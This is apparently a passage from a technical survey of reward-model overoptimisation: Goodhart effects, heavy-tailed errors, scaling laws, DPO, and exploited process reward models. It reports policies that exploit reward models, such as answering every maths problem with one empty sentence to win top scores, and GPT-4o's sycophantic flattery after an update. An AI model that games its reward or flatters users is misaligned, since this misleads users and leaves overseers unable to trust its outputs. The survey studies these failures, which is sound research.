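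The effect of the predictor's mistakes depends heavily on their direction. Suppose the predictor is again exactly right on 99% of outputs, but the other 1% are excellent outputs with a true score of 1 that it scores as 0. The mean squared error is still 0.01 and the bounds are still 0.29, 0.57 and 1.13. Yet best-of-16 picks a misjudged output only if all sixteen draws are misjudged, which practically never happens. The agent misses some excellent outputs, but the predictor is almost perfectly accurate on the ones it picks. Held-out accuracy and e² are the same for this predictor as for the one that failed 92% of the time, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

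Huang and colleagues' experiments show a similar contrast between real reward models. They drew about 20,000 answers per question from several language models and ran best-of-N on subsets of them, with N as high as 8,192. At the largest N, C is about 4,096, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the bound is vacuous unless e is below 1/64. If every error were a full point, meeting that condition would require the predictor to be wrong on no more than about one output in 4,100. Probably none of the four reward models they tested was that accurate.

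Even so, three of the four improved the results. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with these three raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B by 22%, 58% and 64% relative to its starting accuracy. With OASST, the fourth and smallest, accuracy fell by 12%. On a harder set of maths problems, the three raised accuracy by 47%, 133% and 102%, and OASST lowered it by 20%.

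Huang and colleagues examined reward-model scores for answers to one GSM8K question from another language model, Gemma-2-2B. ArmoRM, the best of the four reward models, scored a correct answer above every wrong one. Best-of-N will therefore settle on a correct answer to that question once N is large enough, even if ArmoRM misranks lower-scoring answers.

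## Why optimisation finds the predictor's overestimates

Even if a predictor scores outputs too low as often as too high, an agent that optimises against it will end up mostly with overestimates. The agent keeps outputs with high predicted scores, and overestimation raises an output's predicted score. The harm depends on how common very large errors are and which outputs they affect.

### The optimiser's curse

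*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who always picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With a thousand worthless projects, the highest estimate averages 3.24.

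The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one then tends to be chosen whatever the errors are. Smith and Winkler replaced their figures for this case in a 2007 correction, but the trend was the same.

Overestimation alone disappoints the analyst but does no damage, because none of the three projects would have returned anything. Optimisation does damage only if the search favours outputs that are actually worse.

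### When the errors are normal

Let X be an output's true score and Z the predictor's error, so that the predicted score is S = X + Z. Suppose that under the reference policy X and Z are independent and normal, both with mean zero. Then

expected X, given S = s: s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

For normal variables, the expected value of X given S is a linear function of S with slope Cov(X, S) / Var(S). Because Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). If X and Z both have variance 1, the slope is one half, so an output with a predicted score of 4 has an expected true score of 2 and an expected error of 2.

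A true score of 2 is still better than about 98% of what the reference policy produces, and more optimisation keeps helping:

| N in best-of-N | Average predicted score | Average true score | Average true score with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The gap between predicted and true scores widens with N, but the average true score never falls. A much less accurate predictor only slows the improvement. If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, best-of-1,000 still reaches an average true score of 1.02.

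Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how unreliable the estimate is. When all the errors have the same variance, this multiplies every score by the same factor, and the agent picks the same output as before. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose Var(X) is 1. A familiar kind of output with a predicted score of 3 and an error variance of 0.25 has a corrected score of 2.4. An unfamiliar output with a predicted score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has a corrected score of 1, so the agent should choose the familiar one.

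*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat: "just use Bayes!" But the Bayesian correction depends on how large the predictor's errors are on unfamiliar outputs, which held-out tests don't measure.

### When bad outputs have noisier scores

The formula assumes that the errors are equally spread out for good and bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers what happens when they are not. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Best-of-N helps with a few draws, but with many, the highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer, because the wider distribution extends to higher scores.

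If both sets of scores are normal, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the highest wrong answer catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

N = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2·(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 3,000 draws. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it gives about seven. These are only rough estimates of the N at which accuracy peaks.

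*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for normal errors whose spread depends on the true score. As N grows, the average true score of best-of-N's picks approaches the true score at which the errors have the widest spread. If that score is below the reference policy's average, best-of-N eventually does worse than a random draw. In one of the paper's simulations, the true score fell at large N even though the predictor's ranking accuracy was 83%.

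### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also cancel the benefit of optimisation if very large ones are common enough. Suppose half the outputs are right, with a true score of 1, and half are wrong, with a true score of 0. A right output has a predicted score of s if its error is s − 1, and a wrong one if its error is s. The odds that an output with this score is right are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the errors.

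The table compares three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 1, Laplace with scale 1 (the density falls by a factor of e for each unit further from zero), and a power law (the density is proportional to 1/z⁴ for errors z of 1 or more).

| Predicted score | Share right, normal error | Share right, Laplace error | Share right, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 94% |
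| 4 | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the last, so a higher score is stronger evidence that the output is right. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence either way. Best-of-N then returns to the 50% it would get by drawing at random. A test limited to outputs that score around 2 would have made the power-law predictor look like the best of the three.

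Gui and colleagues prove that the same three patterns hold whenever errors are independent and true scores have an upper limit. They also simulated best-of-N with up to 512 draws, using errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, the true score rose and then fell in every setting they tried. With thirty, it was still rising at 512 draws, but the theory predicts that it will eventually lose all its gains, so a rising curve does not rule out a fall at a larger N.

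The effect of selecting for high predictions also depends on whether the errors or the true scores have the thicker tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true scores have, predicted and true scores are negatively correlated among the highest predicted scores. If the true scores have the thicker tail, an extreme prediction mostly reflects real quality.

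### Why a limit on KL divergence may not help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers usually subtract from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, to keep the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the predicted scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that high scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Policies can then reach arbitrarily high average predicted scores while staying within any KL limit, however small.

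Suppose one in t³ of the reference policy's outputs has a predicted score above t. A new policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise produces an output that scores above 1,000. Its average predicted score is about 15 higher, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces an output scoring above a million once in 100,000 times achieves the same increase with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the predicted scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an increase of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

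Almost all of this policy's outputs are the same as before, so its average true score hardly changes unless the true scores are heavy-tailed as well. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true score without limit if the errors and true scores are independent and light-tailed and the true scores have no upper limit.

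Training won't necessarily find a bad policy just because one exists. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the predicted score and the KL divergence will both grow during training, which would allow real improvement. Engineers can also rule out the catastrophe by capping the predicted score, but a cap causes problems where extreme outcomes matter. For example, capped rewards give a stock-trading agent no incentive to avoid huge losses.

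Best-of-N is less exposed because it can't make any output more than N times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy tails, the predicted score under best-of-N grows at most as a power of log N. This keeps the predicted score from becoming very large at a tiny KL divergence, but the true score can still fall back to the reference policy's average, as in the power-law column above.

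### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama were approximately normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

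Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average and was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, roughly that of best-of-1.7-million sampling. This is some evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

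Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true scores fell under optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which outputs with true scores between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors and all other outputs have none. The errors average zero at every true score, but the highest predicted scores go to outputs in that middle range, and the expected true score stops rising.

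Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on 256 answers to each of a large set of maths problems. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy never fell significantly as the number of draws grew. When they saw only the answer, the accuracy of one model, Tulu, peaked at four draws on the harder problem set and had fallen six percentage points by 256. This decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept the usual format and masked the question, so the missing information can't be the whole cause. In a separate collection covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and confined to code generation. But that collection has only 32 answers per question, so it is weak evidence about larger searches.

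### Features the predictor ignores

The errors discussed so far have been random, but errors can also grow systematically as the agent leaves the training domain, especially if the predictor doesn't account for something people value. For example, a reward model may give politeness no weight because every answer in its training data was polite.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes people care about. Its example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true score is their sum, but the designers reward only revenue and engagement. All four draw on limited resources, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

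Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, which gives a true score of 16 and a predicted score of 2. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true score rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the predicted score is then only 10, and the agent can raise it to 14.1 by cutting diversity and well-being to zero. This lowers the true score to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

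The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be as large as you like, whichever attributes the designers leave out, under three main conditions:

- The omitted attributes can fall far enough.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute can be enough for this.
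- The agent continues until the predicted score is as high as it can go.

The argument depends on the shared resource limit. If the agent could increase revenue without taking anything from well-being, leaving well-being out of its objective would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent that holds the omitted attributes fixed produces real gains. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not how soon the losses begin.

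### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score | The analyst's three worthless projects |
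| Extremal | Selection reaches inputs on which the relationship is different | A wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed |
| Causal | Someone changes the score, or something connected to it, without the usual effect on the target feature | Gassing green tomatoes to redden them |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the score for its own ends | The story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

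The kinds often occur together. The tomato growers' case is both causal and adversarial, because they pursue their own goal by changing the tomatoes' colour without making them riper. Independent heavy-tailed error is regressional, although Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model uses normal noise, and selection still helps when the noise is normal. An ignored feature is mainly an extremal problem, because the predictor may be accurate near the starting point and fail only once the agent has greatly reduced that feature.

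The distinction between regressional and extremal effects is useful in practice because a Bayesian correction can allow for random error of known size but can't reveal that a relationship reverses on inputs nobody has examined. This holds even if, as the post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues, regressional effects are not what Goodhart's original law was about and "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful.

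### Images that maximise a classifier's confidence

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reports an early experiment on what a search finds when it maximises a predictor's output. The experiment used AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and a simpler network that recognised handwritten digits with a 0.94% error rate. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly made random changes to images and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some class.

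Within 50 generations, the digit network assigned 99.99% confidence to images that looked like static to people. Altering images pixel by pixel worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

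The patterns contained features of their target classes. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. The search only had to produce the features that separate one class from the others, and it often repeated them many times. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy.

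They also checked whether a second network, trained identically from a different random start, made the same mistakes. For ImageNet, the second network gave 64% of the images the same label as the first, but both networks were at least 99% confident on only 6%. Among the images with matching labels, 97% got a higher score from the network they had evolved against. The search had therefore found features that both networks used, and then added errors peculiar to one of them. Averaging three networks with different architectures didn't stop the search from finding images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

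Adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class had mixed results. The digit network was still easy to fool after fifteen rounds of retraining. For AlexNet, one round cut median confidence in fooling images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same kind of pattern generator into the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the generator's style.

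Later classifiers are harder to fool in this way. In adversarial training, engineers find the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, and train on the altered image. Maximising the confidence of a classifier trained like this often produces images that people can recognise. This is relevant to a dispute about whether the image a classifier rates as most face-like would look like a face. Adversarial training protects best against the kind and size of change used in training, and it usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs.

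## Experiments with learned reward models

When an agent optimises against a reward model, the loss of quality is often harder to spot than it was with the images that fooled AlexNet, which anyone could see weren't starfish. Experimenters therefore need a separate measure of the true score. Atari video games provide one, because each game has a built-in score that researchers can hide from the agent and compare with the reward model's output afterwards.

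### Atari games

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing agents with a reward model learned from comparisons of short clips of play. They normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. In one variation, they collected them all at the start, so the reward model stayed fixed as the agent trained. On Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became extremely long.

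They attributed the failure to the agent reaching different situations as it improved, when the early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of the true reward. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback during training. The failure was mild, since the agent played the defensive half of the game properly.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine games and added recordings of human play for the agent to imitate. The fullest schedule used 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, with 500 comparisons made before the main training began and the rest during it. In most runs a program made the comparisons from the hidden game score, so careless human labelling can't explain the reward model's errors in those runs.

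With continuing feedback, the agents outscored humans on two games and did better than pure imitation on most. But on Private Eye, training on preferences made the agent much worse than one that only imitated the recordings, unless the reward model also learned to rank the recordings above the agent's early play. Agents persistently exploited the reward model's errors only when Ibarz and colleagues froze the feedback.

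The Atari studies show that freezing a reward model can do harm, and that agents find the model's errors through ordinary training. They don't measure how far agents can optimise against a frozen reward model before the true score starts to fall.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, called the gold reward model, to stand in for the true score. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences.

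Gao and colleagues had a language model with 1.2 billion parameters write pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They kept back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the language model's answers against each reward model, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. They scored the results with the gold model, on a scale where the reference policy averages zero and the standard deviation is one.

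The true score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, these formulas describe the true score:

best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the answers improve and β how strongly further optimisation worsens them. If β were zero, the true score would grow in proportion to d for ever, which is approximately what happens when the errors are normal and independent of the true scores.

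Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to the reference policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats (about 150 draws), all the improvement would be gone at 16 nats (about 24 million draws). Under the second formula, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the reference policy's level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

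Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out different shapes, so a good fit to the data they used would prove little. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment with 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. They didn't test the reinforcement-learning formula in this way, and it can't hold very close to the reference policy because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the predicted scores, which were harder to model than the true ones.

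The smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question the true score can jump around, as it did when a reward model with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws (N) | Answer chosen | Predicted score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
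| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but best-of-100 selected a much worse one with a higher predicted score. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on β, so a modest fall in β can move it a long way. With α = 1, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 would move the peak from about 7 nats to about 55 and raise its height from 1.4 to 2.5.

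More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. On held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A penalty raised the predicted score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably change the true score. The policy followed the same curve of true score against KL divergence and stopped sooner, much as if training had ended early. A penalty of the right size can therefore keep the policy from going past the peak, but finding that size requires some measure of the true score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive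 to their training settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm also limits how much the policy changes at each update, which slows growth in KL divergence even without a penalty.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the predicted score nor the true score. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the true score against the predicted score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

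They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. For example, in other experiments with the same kind of instructions, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This explanation fits β falling as reward models get larger, since larger models generalise better, but they didn't test it separately.

The study's main limitation is the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the small models' scores may match the gold model's more closely than they would match people's judgements. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Most of the evidence comes from one set of instructions and from models too weak to manipulate a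 reward model deliberately, and they expect that their formulas may break down for models that can. They tried only two sizes of policy, and found about the same amount of overoptimisation in both.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule for the height of the peak in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

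A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and Aouad and colleagues paired these to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192, and recorded the largest average gain in true score that each reward model achieved at any N. If M is the number of comparisons, the peak gain followed

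peak gain = a + b·√(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model this accounts for 99.2% of the variation among ten training runs of different sizes. A formula with √M accounts for 80.3%, and one with M itself for 57.1%. Plain log M does almost as well, at 99.0%, and the data can't separate it from the square root. For the two larger reward models the square root fits significantly better, provided the labels contain no noise. Aouad and colleagues also trained on noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and the fits were then slightly looser, at 95% to 96%.

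Both candidate formulas grow very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling √(log M) requires raising M to the fourth power, which from 600 comparisons means about 130 billion. The next tenfold increase after 300,000 would add 0.31, compared with 0.34 for the previous one. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore unlikely to be enough to raise the peak much.

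Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model. It assumes a large pool of possible answers whose true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Only a share p of the pool suits any given prompt, and the agent learns about the answers only through M comparisons. Two things limit the gain in this model.

One is the KL divergence. A policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain at most σ·√(2K), however good its information is. The other is the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average no more than 2pM of those suit the prompt. Even with a perfect ranking of these, the agent can only choose the best one, and the best of n normal draws averages no more than σ·√(2·log n) above the mean. Combining the two limits gives

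gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The formula suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some of the possible gain, while a larger one moves the policy further than the data justify. Ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many draws for best-of-N. The absolute budget is harder to estimate, because p is an idealised quantity that nobody has measured. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 12.6 nats if every answer suits every prompt, but 5.7 if one in a thousand does.

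This theory explains why the gain is bounded, but not why the true score falls. The reward model in the proof gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons, so predicted and true scores agree on average. An agent that exceeded its budget would waste effort without making its answers worse. Real reward models also give high scores to unfamiliar answers whose true scores are lower, and the theory doesn't model this.

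The experiments are limited because Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the amount and variety of data always grew together. They also used no human labels and trained no policy. Besides best-of-N, they tested only a method that reweights sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it gave almost the same fits.

### Training without a separate reward model

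Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses a fact about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: the best possible policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. Solving for r gives

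r = λ·log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. DPO puts this expression into the usual formula for human choices and adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The policy is then its own reward model, and DPO doesn't search for answers that score highly on it.

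Even so, the true score rises and then falls here too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. Another language model, GPT-4, judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

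As the KL divergence grew, this win rate first rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak penalties, the policies often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape they had used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. These results therefore support the general pattern of a rise and fall more than either formula.

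Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons, in which the first and second answers each beat the other once. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of those two answers, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives each of them half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged, and gives the other two equally rarely. In a simple simulated environment, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted probability towards sequences missing from the data. The two reward models for long answers that agreed on every comparison had the same problem, but in DPO the unsupported guess changes the agent's behaviour directly, without any search.

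Length was one of the shortcuts these policies learned. The smaller models' implicit rewards depended on it more than the larger models' did. Penalising length changed the shape of the curve but didn't remove the decline, so length can't be the only cause. GPT-4's judgement is also a proxy for human judgement, and it may reward some of the same shortcuts that the policies learned.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

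Engineers usually choose between reward models by testing them on held-out comparisons. This works only if the reward model that does better on the test also produces a better policy.

Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they had reached that loss through larger size or more data. They found what they call weak evidence for this in the gold scores from best-of-1,000 sampling. Their reward models ranged from barely better than guessing to well trained, and over such a range it would be surprising to find no relationship between held-out loss and gold score.

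Rafailov and colleagues found a much weaker link between how accurately a policy's implicit reward picked the preferred summary and the policy's win rate. DPO and SLiC showed little or no correlation. IPO showed a weak positive one, but only because larger models were better at both tasks. Among models of the same size, a more accurate implicit reward didn't mean a better policy. Training loss didn't predict win rate any better.

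These results may be compatible. A held-out test can separate a poor reward model from a good one and still fail to rank several decent ones, as with the fifty copies of ResNet-50. The studies also measured accuracy in different circumstances. Gao and colleagues compared separate reward models at a fixed amount of optimisation, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used the same network as policy and reward model, and their policies had moved different distances from the reference policy. A policy that has moved further writes summaries less like those in the test, so its test accuracy is less relevant to what it now produces.

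Both studies used stand-ins for human judgement, and neither shows how much accuracy matters for reward models in commercial use. Held-out accuracy is a reasonable way to reject a bad reward model, but engineers choosing between two good ones should optimise against both and examine the results.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

A language model usually writes out its reasoning when it solves a maths problem, and a process reward model scores each step as well as the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leaves less room for error. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only a process reward model for the reward, and checked the final answers separately.

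The experiments used two openly available process reward models. With Skywork (1.5 billion parameters), the predicted score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen (7 billion parameters), the predicted score reached its maximum of 1.0 within a hundred training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

By the end of the Qwen run, the policy answered every problem with the same single sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen reward model learned to find the first wrong step in a solution, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. A reply with no mathematics has no wrong steps, so it scores highly. In one sense this score is correct, so the failure lies at least partly in the choice of target feature. The designers wanted solved problems but rewarded the absence of mistakes. In ordinary solutions the two go together,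 because few people who try to solve a problem leave out the mathematics.

The Skywork reward model estimates how likely the reasoning is to succeed, and the policy trained on it wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To see what had raised the scores, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to problems from the following year's competition reworded without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average predicted score |
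|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by only about 0.02 on average with a larger Skywork model, so the general effect of rewording probably doesn't explain the drop. The 57% that remained after rewording isn't necessarily real progress, because the policy may have learned to include kinds of content that Skywork overrates, as the accuracy figures suggest.

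The choice of policy may make these results look more dramatic than they are. A model this small solves hardly any AIME problems before training, so there were very few correct solutions to reinforce and very little accuracy to lose. The Skywork run is better described as a failure to improve than as a decline from a peak. By contrast, the policies in Huang and colleagues' more successful best-of-N experiments already solved a useful share of their maths problems. Best-of-N also couldn't have collapsed into one empty sentence unless the reference policy already wrote that sentence fairly often.

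### The GPT-4o episode

In a well-known case from deployment, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because such feedback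 can favour agreeable answers. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the evaluation and user-test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

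The episode resembles overoptimisation, since training raised a measure of approval while the quality OpenAI cared about got worse. But the account doesn't establish that a reward model failed outside its training distribution. OpenAI doesn't say whether a learned predictor turned the button presses into a reward, and it gives no predicted or true scores. OpenAI also released several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed.

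A simpler explanation is that the mistake was to reward short-term approval in the first place. If users press thumbs-up more often for flattery, a predictor of thumbs-up could have been perfectly accurate on the new answers. OpenAI's trial with users makes this more plausible, because those users were reacting to the updated model's own answers, which a held-out test doesn't include. The trial didn't catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, which was close to what the new signal already rewarded.

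## Experiments with predictors of molecules, proteins and other designs

Engineering design is a good place to test predictors under optimisation because a laboratory can measure how strongly a protein binds to its target or how brightly it glows, whereas no instrument measures how helpful a chatbot's answer is. Engineers fit a predictor to designs they have already measured, use a search algorithm to find the design with the highest predicted score, and then make or simulate that design to find its true score. In offline model-based optimisation, they cannot measure anything new until the search is over, so the predictor stays fixed during the search. The main difficulty, according to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), is that the data may barely cover the region where the best designs lie.

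Making thousands of molecules is expensive, so many studies score them with a second predictor instead of measuring them. The results then depend on that second predictor, much as Gao and colleagues' results depended on their gold reward model.

### Molecules that only one predictor rates highly

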